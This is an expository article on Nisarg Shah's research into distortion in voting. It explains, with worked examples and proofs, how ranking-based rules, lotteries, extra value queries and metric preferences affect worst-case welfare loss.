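# Nisarg Shah's work on distortion in voting and what it implies for preference aggregation

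## What is distortion, and what part has Nisarg Shah played in studying it?

Distortion measures how much total welfare a group of voters can lose, in the worst case, because their voting rule relies on rankings. A ranking shows that a voter prefers one option to another, but not by how much, so two electorates can cast identical ballots even when very different outcomes would be best for each. The measure comes from computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and other collective decisions. Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has studied distortion since his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He has helped prove several of the main theorems about it and co-wrote the 2021 survey of research on distortion.

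### Rankings, utilities and welfare

The theory of distortion assumes that voters have a numerical value for each option but that the ballot does not ask for these values, even though asking would be the most direct way to find the option that does voters the most good in total. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, give the usual reasons for not asking. People find it hard to put numerical values on options, and stating them precisely takes effort. Most people find it much easier to rank options, and their everyday choices often reveal a ranking anyway. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, add that voters may not know their own values.

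The formal model has n voters and m alternatives, the options on the ballot. Each voter has a utility for each alternative, which is a non-negative number measuring how much the voter values it. The social welfare of an alternative is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. Each voter ranks the alternatives from highest utility to lowest, and a voting rule selects a winner based on all the voters' rankings. Much of the literature also assumes unit-sum utilities, where each voter's utilities for all the alternatives add up to 1.

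Plurality elects the alternative that the most voters rank first. The Borda rule gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative, and elects the alternative with the most points. Suppose three voters rank a, then b, then c, while two voters rank b, then c, then a. Plurality elects a, with three first places against two. Borda elects b, with 7 points against 6 for a and 2 for c. Which winner is better for the voters depends on how much each voter values each alternative, which the rankings don't record. If the three supporters of a value only a, then a has a welfare of 3 and b has at most 2. If they like b almost as much as a, and the other two voters value only b, then b has a welfare of about 3.5 and a has about 1.5.

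Distortion turns this ignorance into a score for the rule. Take the welfare of the best alternative and divide it by the welfare of the alternative that the rule elects. The distortion of a rule f is the worst value of that ratio:

distortion(f) = sup [ max SW(j) ÷ SW(winner under f) ]

SW is social welfare, the maximum is over all alternatives j, and the supremum (the least upper bound) is over every possible electorate with m alternatives. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best alternative, and a distortion of 4 means its winner always has at least a quarter of the best achievable welfare. A deterministic rule names one winner, while a randomized rule gives each alternative a probability of winning, so the denominator is its expected welfare.

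### A hundred voters and two alternatives

Anshelevich and colleagues open with an election between two options, a and b. To put numbers on it, suppose that 50 of 100 voters slightly prefer a, valuing it at 0.51 and b at 0.49. The other 50 strongly prefer b, valuing it at 1 and a at 0. The vote is tied, so the rule could elect a. The total welfare from a is 50 × 0.51 = 25.5, while the total from b is 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 1 = 74.5, which is 2.9 times as much. As the a-voters come closer to indifference, the totals approach 25 and 75, and the ratio approaches 3.

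Electing b instead can lose just as much. Suppose the intensities are swapped, so that the a-voters value a at 1 and b at 0, while the b-voters value b at 0.51 and a at 0.49. Now a is worth 74.5 and b is worth 25.5. Every ballot is the same as before, so a rule that chose b in the earlier case must choose b again, however it counts the rankings. Tossing a coin gives an expected welfare of 50 in either case and a ratio of about 1.5, which roughly halves the worst case but does not remove the loss.

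With two alternatives and unit-sum utilities, a majority vote can also lose at most a factor of 3 in welfare. At least half of the n voters rank the winner first, and each of them must value it at 0.5 or more, so the winner's total is at least n/4. The two alternatives' totals add up to n, so the loser's total is at most 3n/4. With more alternatives, the possible loss grows quickly.

The extreme utilities in the example are typical of worst cases. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, proves that for any set of rankings and any choice of winner, there is a worst case in which every voter values their top few alternatives equally and the rest at zero. Under unit-sum utilities, each voter assigns 1/r to each of their top r alternatives, where r can differ between voters. In the example, the a-voters' utilities approach this pattern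 with r = 2, and the b-voters' utilities match it with r = 1.

In the proof, one tests whether the ratio can exceed a value d by fixing a rival alternative and maximizing, for each voter separately, the utility for the rival minus d times the utility for the rule's choice. This expression is linear, and any unit-sum utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of the top-r patterns, so one of those patterns always maximizes it.

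A worst case of this kind combines voters who are indifferent among several favourites with voters who want only one option. Real electorates may look nothing like that, and whether a rule looks good or bad can depend on whether we analyse the worst case or the average case. Boutilier and colleagues show that if every utility is an independent, uniform draw from an interval, Borda maximizes expected welfare among all rules. In the worst case, however, Borda's distortion is unbounded. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, call it a longstanding tension in the field that plurality achieves the best distortion possible for a deterministic rule, of order m², even though it ignores everything below first place and is vulnerable to spoiler candidates.

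### How Shah came to the subject

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, at a workshop on cooperating software agents. According to Boutilier and colleagues, they studied deterministic rules, found that these inevitably do badly on general utilities, and so focused on highly structured utilities. In work that first appeared in 2012, Boutilier and colleagues, including Procaccia, assumed very little about the utilities, allowed the rule to randomize, and looked for the rule with the least possible distortion instead of evaluating existing rules.

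Shah had started a PhD under Procaccia at Carnegie Mellon the year before. Most of the resulting thesis, *Optimal Social Decision Making* (Shah, 2016), is about dividing goods fairly and recovering a true ranking from noisy votes. One chapter covers joint work with Ioannis Caragiannis, Swaprava Nath and Procaccia on what the thesis calls implicit utilitarian voting. The work extends distortion from a single winner to a set of winners, such as a committee or the restaurants for a group's next four lunches. It assumes that each voter's utility for a set is their utility for their favorite option in it.

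The chapter also introduces regret, which is the difference per voter between the best possible welfare and the welfare under the rule, whereas distortion is their ratio. In the hundred-voter example, the regret is 0.49. Shah and the co-authors compared voting rules on synthetic and real preference data, and the rule that minimizes worst-case regret did best on average. This held even when they scored the rules by distortion, where one would expect the rule that minimizes worst-case distortion to do best. Shah had no theoretical explanation for this and left it as an open question. Computing the regret-minimizing rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large elections is unlikely to exist, but their program handled 15 voters and 50 alternatives in under ten seconds, and they built it into RoboVote, a free website for group decisions.

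The thesis won AAMAS's 2016 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award. After a year as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, Shah joined the University of Toronto in 2017 and became an associate professor there in 2023. Shah's curriculum vitae shows regular papers on distortion from those years. They cover how many bits of information a rule needs from each voter, what happens when preferences reflect distance, how to choose committees and public budgets, and how much it helps to ask each voter a few extra questions. The paper on extra questions, with Soroush Ebadian, won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference in 2025. Shah also ran workshops on distortion in 2020 and 2024. Distortion is one of several topics Shah works on, and the paper for which Shah shared the Game Theory Society's Kalai Prize in 2024 was on fair division.

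### The 2021 survey

Shah wrote the survey with Elliot Anshelevich, Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Alexandros Voudouris for IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, fifteen years after the measure first appeared. They organize the field by the assumptions researchers make about utilities. In the normalized setting, each voter's utilities add up to 1 but are otherwise almost unrestricted, and deterministic rules have high distortion. In the metric setting, voters and alternatives are points in a space, a voter's loss is their distance from the winner, and good rules keep the total loss within a small constant factor of the minimum. Shorter sections cover related problems, such as matching people to items, and voters who misreport their preferences to get a better result.

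The broadest proposal in the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues is to treat distortion as a general measure of what a decision loses through incomplete information, whether or not that information consists of rankings. A rule might receive rankings plus each voter's answers to a few numerical questions, or only a fixed number of bits from each voter. In a country that votes by district, the final count may use only the name of each district's winner, which adds to the loss from the ballots. In each case, distortion can be measured by the same ratio of best welfare to achieved welfare.

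The survey's six open problems reflect this wider view. Two are to find the best distortion of any randomized rule in the metric setting, and the best distortion for matching at minimum total distance when the matchmaker has only rankings. Researchers have since narrowed the range for randomized metric rules to between 2.112 and 2.753, according to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025). Three more concern the tradeoff between information and loss: where else a few queries or a few bits per voter would help, and what other partial evidence of intensity a rule could use. The last is about district elections with randomized rules, committees or more general spaces.

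Other researchers later connected distortion to the training of AI systems on human feedback, which Anshelevich and colleagues do not discuss. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies distortion to policies trained on people's comparisons.

### Comparing utilities between people

Measuring distortion requires adding one person's utility to another's, and an old objection holds that such sums have no meaning. Aziz's note *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, to which the survey refers readers on this point, cites the economist Lionel Robbins for the objection. Boutilier and colleagues say a utilitarian must assume that people have numerical utilities, that comparisons between people are valid, and that the sum is the right thing to maximize. They grant that none of these assumptions holds in every setting, but think all three hold roughly in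 areas such as e-commerce. The standard theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, infers a person's utilities from their choices among gambles. This gives a scale for one person but little basis for comparing it with anyone else's.

The hundred voters show how much depends on this. Multiply every a-voter's utilities by 100. Each a-voter would still rank the alternatives the same way and accept the same gambles, so nothing in their behaviour has changed. But a now totals 2,550 and b totals 2,500, and the "best" alternative has switched. (The switch comes at a factor of 50.)

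Normalization prevents this by giving every voter the same total utility. Among the arguments Aziz collects for it are that it is fair, since a voter who spreads one unit of utility over the alternatives has, in effect, one vote, and that it stops anyone from taking over the outcome by reporting enormous numbers. Aziz concedes that there is also a practical motive, since without some bound on utilities there is little hope of proving a useful guarantee.

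A more interesting argument avoids comparison between people altogether. Suppose that a rule has distortion d under unit-sum utilities. Then no other alternative can give every voter at least d times the utility the winner gives them, and some voter more than that, because its total welfare would be more than d times the winner's. This guarantee compares each voter only with themselves, so it still holds if any voter's utilities are multiplied by a positive number. A bound on distortion therefore implies a weakened form of Pareto optimality that a critic like Robbins could accept.

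However, this guarantee is much weaker than the one about welfare. In the hundred-voter election, a and b both satisfy it perfectly, since moving from either one to the other makes half the voters worse off. It therefore misses the gap between 25.5 and 74.5 that the example was meant to show. The argument also covers only multiplying someone's utilities by a constant. Adding a constant can break it, so the utilities still need a meaningful zero.

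The unit-sum assumption also has the drawback of giving the same total weight to a voter whose livelihood depends on the result and to one who will barely notice it. Ebadian and colleagues describe a different assumption, unit-range, under which each voter's favourite gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. With two alternatives, this rules out weak preferences, so a and b would both total 50 and the tie on the ballots would be a real tie in welfare. The factor of 3 therefore depends on a choice of scale that cannot be determined from the ballots.

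Economists have not settled how to measure and compare utilities either. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, still count this as a key difficulty in applying utilitarianism. They propose another normalization, designed so that a transfer from a rich population to a poor one raises total welfare.

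## How much welfare can rankings lose, and how much does extra information recover?

With unit-sum utilities and two alternatives, a majority vote loses at most a factor of 3 in welfare. With m alternatives, plurality loses at most a factor of m². If there are n voters, the plurality winner gets at least n/m first-place votes. Each voter's utilities sum to 1, so each values their favourite at 1/m or more, and the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No alternative can have welfare above n, which is m² times that minimum.

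Caragiannis, Nath, Procaccia and Shah proved in their work on committees that no deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Anshelevich and colleagues describe the kind of electorate the proof uses. In one such electorate, 80 voters rank ten alternatives. Eight of the alternatives get 10 first places each. The other two, b and c, get none, but 40 voters rank b second and the other 40 rank c second.

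Suppose the rule elects c. The voters who rank c second might care only about their favourite, while the others split their utility equally between their favourite and b. Then c has a welfare of 0, b has a welfare of 20, and the ratio is infinite. The same can happen if the rule elects b, so it should elect one of the other eight alternatives, say x. Suppose x's ten supporters rank c second. If they are indifferent among all the alternatives, x has a welfare of 1. The 40 voters who rank b second can still value it at 0.5 each, and the indifferent voters add 1, so b has a welfare of 21. For larger m, the ratio in this example grows like m²/4.

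Nothing below second place matters in the example, which helps explain how plurality can be optimal while ignoring most of the ballot. The example also shows the danger of electing an alternative that nobody ranks first, which Borda readily does. Suppose 50 voters rank a, c, d, b and 50 rank b, c, d, a. Borda gives c 200 points, a and b 150 each, and d 100, so c wins. If all the voters care only about their favourite, c has zero welfare and Borda's distortion is unbounded. But if they all value c as much as their favourite, c has a welfare of 50 against 25 for a or b, and is the right compromise. Plurality elects a or b in both cases.

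### Choosing by lottery

In the tied hundred-voter election, tossing a coin cut the worst-case distortion from about 3 to about 1.5, and no rule can guarantee better than 1.5 with two alternatives. A lottery helps because utilities that make one alternative a terrible winner usually make another a good one, and the lottery gives both a chance of winning.

Boutilier and colleagues built a rule on this idea for any number of alternatives. Each voter gives 1/k points to the alternative they rank in position k, so their first choice gets 1 point and their second gets 1/2. An alternative's total is its harmonic score. Half the time, the rule picks an alternative with probability proportional to its harmonic score. Otherwise it picks one uniformly at random.

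To see why this works, let W be the welfare of the best alternative. A voter who ranks it in position k values it at 1/k at most, because they value the k − 1 alternatives above it at least as much and their values sum to 1. Its harmonic score is therefore at least W. The scores of all alternatives sum to nH, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, so the rule picks the best alternative with probability at least W/(2nH). This keeps the distortion below 2nH/W, a good guarantee when W is large. The uniform draw has an expected welfare of n/m, which keeps the distortion below 2mW/n, a good guarantee when W is small. The product of the two bounds is 4mH whatever W is, so the smaller one is at most 2√(mH).

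H grows like the logarithm of m, so the distortion is of order √(m log m). With 100 alternatives, it is at most about 46, while the example above shows that every deterministic rule has distortion of at least 2,451. The harmonic rule is also strategyproof, meaning that voters can't raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh proved in 2018 that no strategyproof rule has distortion of a lower order.

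Boutilier and colleagues also showed that no lottery based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below √m/2. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and 1,000 voters, and ten of the alternatives get 100 first places each. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten, call it A, a probability of 0.1 or less. If A's supporters value only A, and the other 900 voters are indifferent among all 100 alternatives, then A has a welfare of 109 and every other alternative has 9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 19, so its distortion is at least 109/19, or about 5.7, which is above the bound of √100/2 = 5.

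That left a small gap between the best known rule and the lower bound. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), including Shah, closed it to within a constant factor with a rule whose distortion is at most 2√m. They reasoned that a large group whose favourites have little chance of winning may be the group that cares most, so a rule that aims for high welfare should represent every large group.

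They borrow a tool from the theory of committee elections. A voter objects to a committee in favour of a if they prefer a to every member. A stable lottery picks a committee of k alternatives at random so that, for every alternative a, the expected number of voters who object in favour of a is below n/k. Such a lottery always exists. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, it is enough to show that, for any probability distribution over the challenger a, some random choice of committee keeps the expected number of objectors below n/k. Drawing the k members independently from the challenger's distribution achieves this. The challenger is then one of k + 1 draws from the same distribution, so the chance that a given voter strictly prefers it to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1), and the expected number of objectors is at most n/(k + 1).

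The stable lottery rule uses committees of √m alternatives. With probability 1/2, it draws a committee from a stable lottery and picks one of its members at random. Otherwise it picks uniformly from all m alternatives. If an alternative a has welfare W, a committee's members have a combined welfare of at least W minus the number of objectors, because each objector accounts for a loss of at most 1 and every other voter values some member at least as much as a. The expected number of objectors is at most n/√m, so a random member has an expected welfare of at least W/√m − n/m. The uniform draw has an expected welfare of n/m, which cancels the subtracted n/m. Each draw is used with probability 1/2, so the rule's expected welfare is at least W/(2√m).

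This guarantee also depends less than the harmonic rule's on how utilities are scaled. If each voter's favourite has utility 1, instead of each voter's utilities adding up to 1, the stable lottery rule still has distortion of order √m, while the harmonic rule's rises to roughly m^(2/3). *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) has since applied stable lotteries to the metric setting.

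### Fairness between groups

Not every decision suits a lottery, but the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time. It then matters whether each group of voters gets a fair share, which Ebadian and colleagues measure with proportional fairness, a concept from network engineering. To compare a division x of the budget with another division y, they divide each voter's utility under y by that voter's utility under x and average these ratios over all voters. The score of x is the highest average that any y can reach. A score of 1 is perfect, and the score is infinite if x gives a voter zero utility when another division would not.

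If the utilities are known, a rule can always find a division that scores 1. From rankings of m alternatives alone, a rule can guarantee a score of at most 2(1 + ln 2m), which is about 12.6 with 100 alternatives. No rule can guarantee a score below half the base-2 logarithm of m. A low score also protects groups. If x scores α, no group containing, say, 30% of the voters could spend 30% of the budget so that every member gets more than α times their utility under x.

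Like the weakened form of Pareto optimality, this result compares each voter only with themselves, so it needs no unit-sum assumption. But it relies on voters being honest, because every strategyproof rule has a score of order √m or worse. For total welfare, requiring strategyproofness increases the distortion by a factor of only about √(log m).

### Are the worst cases too rare to matter?

Real ballots seldom look like the ones in these proofs, which have ten equal blocs and indifferent voters placed where they do the most harm. Rules designed for such cases may therefore protect against problems that don't arise in practice. A partial answer is to take the ballots that voters actually cast and consider the worst case only over the utilities consistent with them.

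Ebadian and colleagues, in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, show how to find the best lottery for a given set of ballots. Because a worst case always exists among the top-r patterns (1/r for each of a voter's top r alternatives), they only need to check those. For one voter and one value of r, a rival's utility minus d times the lottery's is

(1/r) × [(1 if the rival is in the voter's top r, otherwise 0) − d × (the chance that the lottery picks one of the top r)]

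For each rival, we add up every voter's largest value over r. The lottery has distortion of at most d if this sum is zero or less for every rival. The formula multiplies d by the probabilities, and all of these are unknown, so we treat each product of d and a probability as a single unknown. The probabilities add up to 1, so the products add up to d. Minimizing their sum is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Dividing each product by d then gives the lottery's probabilities.

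The program's size grows in proportion to nm, compared with nm² for an earlier one by Boutilier and colleagues. The new program finished within a minute on 99% of 7,742 sets of real rankings from the PrefLib database.

The best guarantee for a particular set of ballots can be better than the worst-case guarantee over all possible ballots. Suppose three voters submit the rankings *a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *a* > *c*, and *a* > *c* > *b*. The best lottery picks *a* with probability 0.59 and *b* with probability 0.41, and its distortion is about 1.54. For the worst set of ballots over three alternatives, every lottery has a distortion of at least 1.835.

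Exact worst cases have also been calculated for rules that give each position in a ranking a fixed number of points. The randomized versions of these rules pick each alternative with probability proportional to its total points.

| Rule | 2 alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |
| Randomized plurality | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
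| Randomized Borda | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Harmonic scores plus 1/m for every position | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Harmonic scores | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Best randomized scoring rule | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Lower bound for any randomized rule | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |

For small elections, these figures are more useful than the orders of growth, and they lead to different advice. Adding 1/m to every harmonic score gives the best growth rate of any randomized scoring rule when m is large. But with five alternatives or fewer, it does worse than plain harmonic scores, which are the best of the well-known rules the authors tested for three, four and five alternatives. Borda has unbounded distortion as a deterministic rule but does respectably as a lottery. Among deterministic scoring rules, plurality is the best the authors found for two or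 three alternatives, but with four or five it helps to give some points for lower places. Even so, the best lottery over five alternatives can lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) average over utilities instead of assuming the worst. They drop the unit-sum assumption and draw every voter's value for every alternative independently from the same distribution. They define average distortion as the expected welfare of the best alternative divided by the expected welfare of the rule's choice. If values are uniform between 0 and some maximum, the average distortion is at most 2 even for a rule that ignores the ballots. Borda's optimality for uniform values is therefore less impressive, since a random pick already achieves at least half of the optimal expected welfare.

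For other distributions, averaging doesn't help. If each value is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, then typically about one voter cares about one alternative and everyone else ranks at random. With enough voters, a rule can't reliably pick out the one meaningful ballot. The best alternative has an expected welfare of at least 0.63, while no rule achieves an expected welfare above 4/m. Every rule therefore has average distortion of order m, which is about as bad as choosing an alternative at random.

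This is still a worst case of sorts, because Caragiannis and Fehrs chose the distribution to make rankings useless, and real voters' values are not independent. But it shows that typical ballots can leave out most of the relevant information, as much as contrived ballots do. When all values are 0 or 1, asking each voter for one number reduces average distortion to a constant.

### Asking voters for more than a ranking

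Rankings lose welfare even though they contain a lot of information. Writing down a ranking of 100 alternatives takes about 525 bits. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) treats the ballot question as part of the voting rule and examines how many bits each voter must send for a given distortion. Shah, a co-author of that paper, continued this work with Mandal and Woodruff in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020).

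According to Ebadian and Shah's summary in *Every Bit Helps* (2025), achieving a distortion of d takes about m/d bits per voter, or about m/d³ if the rule can randomize its questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. A deterministic rule can therefore achieve a distortion of about √m with about √m bits from each voter. A full ranking takes about m log m bits but leaves deterministic rules with a distortion of order m², so most of those bits do little to protect welfare.

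Benadè, Nath, Procaccia and Shah studied one example of a better question in public budgeting, where voters mark every project worth at least a stated amount to them. According to Ebadian and colleagues, these ballots allow a distortion of order log² m, compared with √m log m for the rankings-based method in the same study. Shah has also studied ballots with less information than a ranking, in a 2022 paper with Borodin, Halpern and Latifian where voters list only their top t alternatives.

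Bits are a poor measure of human effort because a voter may have to work out approximate values for many alternatives to send a short message. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) instead assume that voters have already ranked the alternatives, and count how many further questions each one must answer. The main type of question, a value query, asks how much one alternative is worth to the voter. They don't assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, and without that assumption every deterministic rule based on rankings alone has unbounded distortion.

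Asking each voter one question, how much their favourite is worth, brings the distortion down to m. The rule gives each alternative the sum of the answers from voters who rank it first, and elects the one with the highest total. That total is at least 1/m of the sum of all the answers, and no alternative can be worth more than the whole sum. To do better, Amanatidis and colleagues search each ranking for the last alternative worth at least a set fraction of the favourite, and count everything ranked above it as worth that much too. The search takes about log m questions per voter and gives a distortion of order √m. Repeating it with different fractions takes about log² m questions per voter and brings the distortion down to a constant.

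Ebadian and Shah achieve distortion of order √m with only two questions per voter. Their rule first asks each voter how much their favourite alternative is worth to them, and uses the answers as voting weights to find a committee of about √m alternatives that is approximately stable, in the same sense as before. It then asks each voter how much their favourite member of that committee is worth. With a fixed number λ of questions, the committees shrink from round to round and the distortion is of order m^(1/λ), which earlier work had shown to be the best possible. For 1,000 alternatives, m^(1/λ) is about 32 with two questions and 10 with three. A previous two-question method reached √m only when there were at least about as many alternatives as voters, which is not the case in most elections.

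When there are fewer voters than alternatives, n replaces m in the bound. This makes the result useful for assigning n people to n offices, where there are n! possible assignments but the distortion is only of order n^(1/λ).

These bounds give only growth rates and omit a constant that can be large. The proof uses committees that are stable only to within a factor of about 32, and that factor carries over into the guarantee, so the guarantee is weak for an election with five candidates. The exact number of questions needed for constant distortion is also unclear. About log² m are enough, and Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that at least about log m are necessary.

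Numerical answers also bring back the problem of comparing utilities across people. The two-question rule uses the first answers as weights, so voters who exaggerate or think in larger units get more influence. Amanatidis and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold, with worse constants, if every answer is within a constant factor of the truth. But without the unit-sum assumption, a voter could multiply all their answers by a thousand.

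Ebadian and Shah regard both ways of counting effort as extreme, since one treats every bit alike and the other assumes rankings take no effort. They suggest assigning an amount of effort to comparisons and a higher amount to numbers, then looking for the best rule within a limit on total effort.

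## Why does the loss shrink when preferences reflect distance?

Metric distortion drops the unit-sum assumption and treats voters and alternatives as points in a space. A voter's cost for an alternative is the distance between them, so voters rank nearer alternatives higher. The distance could be physical, as when residents choose a site for a library, or represent disagreement on political issues. The social cost of an alternative is its total distance from all the voters. Distortion is now the winner's social cost divided by the lowest social cost of any alternative, again in the worst case.

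The space can have any number of dimensions. Distances only have to be non-negative, be the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Rankings are much more informative when preferences reflect distance. Suppose a and b are a distance of 1 apart and a voter prefers a. The route from a to b through the voter is at least 1 long, and the voter is at least as far from b as from a, so b is at least 0.5 from the voter. No voter's distances to a and b can differ by more than 1, which limits how strongly any voter can prefer one to the other. The shared space also puts all voters' distances on one scale, so no normalization is needed. The model therefore assumes the comparison between people that Robbins objected to.

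These two facts limit the loss from a majority vote. If at least half of the n voters prefer a to b, their distances to b add up to at least n/4. Those voters are no farther from a than from b, and each of the others is at most 1 farther, so electing a instead of b adds at most n/2 to the total distance. That is at most twice the total distance to b, so the total distance to a is at most three times the total distance to b.

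No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, as Anshelevich and colleagues show with a tied election. Suppose candidates a and b are one unit apart. Of 100 voters, 50 stand at b and 50 stand midway between a and b, very slightly nearer to a. If the rule elects a, the voters' total distance from the winner is 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 1 = 75, while b's total would have been 25 (for n voters, 3n/4 against n/4). If the rule elects b, the same ballots could have come from the mirror image of this electorate, where the ratio is again 3. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of 50 in either case, which is a ratio of 2.

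With two alternatives, then, assuming that preferences reflect distance doesn't help. It helps with more alternatives, where the best deterministic guarantee stays at 3 instead of growing like m².

### From 5 to 3

The majority argument applies to any alternative that beats every other one head to head. There may be no such alternative, because a can beat b, b can beat c and c can beat a. Copeland's rule elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head contests. Ties aside, its winner beats each rival directly or beats another alternative that beats that rival. Applying the majority bound twice would give 9, but Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl, who introduced the metric model in 2015, proved a bound of 5 with a more careful argument.

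They conjectured that the lowest achievable distortion was 3 and proposed a rule called Ranked Pairs to achieve it, but that rule's distortion turned out to grow like √m. In 2019, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang achieved a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.236, with a variant of Copeland's rule that takes the size of each majority into account. They also described a condition that would guarantee a distortion of 3, but could not show that some alternative always meets it.

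Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, settled the question with a rule called plurality matching. The rule elects an alternative a if each voter i can be matched with a voter M(i) whose favourite i likes no more than a, with every voter used exactly once as a partner. Voters may be matched with themselves.

The proof that such a winner has distortion of at most 3 is short. Let b be any other alternative and write top(j) for voter j's favourite. Each voter i is at least as close to a as to top(M(i)), and the triangle inequality lets us go there through b:

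d(i, a) ≤ d(i, top(M(i))) ≤ d(i, b) + d(b, top(M(i)))

Now add this up over all voters. The first term on the right gives the social cost of b. Since each voter is a partner exactly once, the second term gives the sum of d(b, top(j)) over all voters j. A second use of the triangle inequality, this time going through j, gives

d(b, top(j)) ≤ d(b, j) + d(j, top(j)) ≤ 2d(j, b)

because j is at least as close to their favourite as to b. The second sum is therefore at most twice b's social cost, and a costs at most three times as much as b.

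The proof gives a better bound if each voter's distance to their favourite is at most α times their distance to any other alternative, for some α below 1. The term 2d(j, b) then becomes (1 + α)d(j, b), and the distortion is at most 2 + α. When a group elects one of its own members and everyone ranks themselves first, α is 0 and the bound is 2.

The hard part was proving that a winner always exists. A classic theorem of Philip Hall's gives a necessary and sufficient condition for alternative *a* to have a complete matching. For every group of voters, the alternatives that *a* equals or beats on at least one of the group's ballots must together have at least as many first-place votes as the group has members. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved by contradiction that some alternative always meets this condition, starting from a smallest election where none does. Their result, the ranking-matching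 lemma, also holds when voters and alternatives have arbitrary weights. With equal weights, it implies that some alternative equals or beats at least x% of the alternatives in any x% of the ballots, where ranking above an alternative on one of those ballots counts as beating it.

### Plurality Veto

Plurality matching would be hard to explain to voters. Kizilkaya and Kempe, in *PLURALITYVETO*, found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee. Each alternative starts with one point for every first-place vote it receives. Voters then take turns removing a point from the alternative they rank lowest among those that still have points. The last alternative to lose its points wins.

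Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and two rank c > b > a. The scores start at 3 for a, 2 for b and 2 for c. The first two voters remove both of c's points. The third also ranks c last, but c is out, so this voter removes a point from b. The next three voters all rank a last and remove its three points. Only b is left, with one point, and b wins when the last voter removes that point.

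Plurality would have elected a. If a's supporters stand midway between a and b, and everyone else stands at a single point with b and c, then the voters' total distance is 5.5 to a and 1.5 to b, a ratio of about 3.7. With m alternatives, plurality's metric distortion is 2m − 1, which is 199 for 100 alternatives.

The veto process produces the matching needed to prove the distortion bound of 3. It pairs each voter with someone whose first-place vote they cancelled. In cancelling that vote, the voter took a point from the alternative they ranked lowest among those that still had points. The eventual winner was one of those alternatives, so the voter likes the winner at least as much as their partner's favourite. Kizilkaya and Kempe make this argument in one paragraph, and a version with fractional points proves the full ranking-matching lemma.

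Voters only have to name their favourite and, later, their least favourite of the remaining alternatives, which takes about log m bits each, but they may have to wait for everyone ahead of them to veto. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) reduces the number of rounds by using the rule on smaller sub-elections. The result can also depend on the order of voting (AIhub, *#IJCAI2022 distinguished paper*, 2022), although the bound of 3 holds for any order. In the seven-voter example, b wins whatever the order.

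### How much a lottery helps

The survey left open how far a lottery can reduce metric distortion. The simplest randomized rule, random dictatorship, elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter. Its distortion with n voters is 3 − 2/n, which is barely below 3 in a large election. The tied election shows that no lottery can guarantee less than 2, and in 2017 Ashish Goel, Anilesh Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that some rule achieves 2. Two groups independently refuted this. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan proved the stronger result in 2022, a lower bound that approaches 2.1126 as the number of alternatives grows. According to MathWorld's *Metric Voting Distortion*, their bound is exact for three alternatives.

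Getting distortion below 3 was difficult because two large families of rules can't do it. The first is rules that always elect some voter's favourite, such as random dictatorship. The second is rules, such as maximal lotteries, that depend only on how many voters prefer each alternative to each of the others.

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy for a game in which two players each name an alternative and the one a random voter prefers wins. If we draw one alternative from this lottery and another from any other lottery, a random voter prefers the second with probability at most 1/2. An alternative that beats every other head to head gets probability 1. If three equal blocs of voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, each alternative gets probability 1/3.

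In *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) showed that maximal lotteries have distortion 3, the best possible for rules that use only pairwise counts. They also showed that the ratio comes close to 3 only when nearly half the voters are clustered tightly around the best alternative. In that case, if well over half the voters prefer x to y, someone in the cluster does too, so x can't be much farther from the best alternative than y. A rule that discards heavily beaten alternatives and then elects a random voter's favourite among the rest therefore does well in these cases. Mixing it with a maximal lottery gives a distortion below 2.753.

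In August 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) and *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) independently lowered that bound to 5/2. Their rule uses a maximal lottery with probability 1/2 and a lottery based on Plurality Veto otherwise. In the second lottery, all voters veto at once, gradually draining points from the alternatives, and each alternative's probability is proportional to its average score over the whole process.

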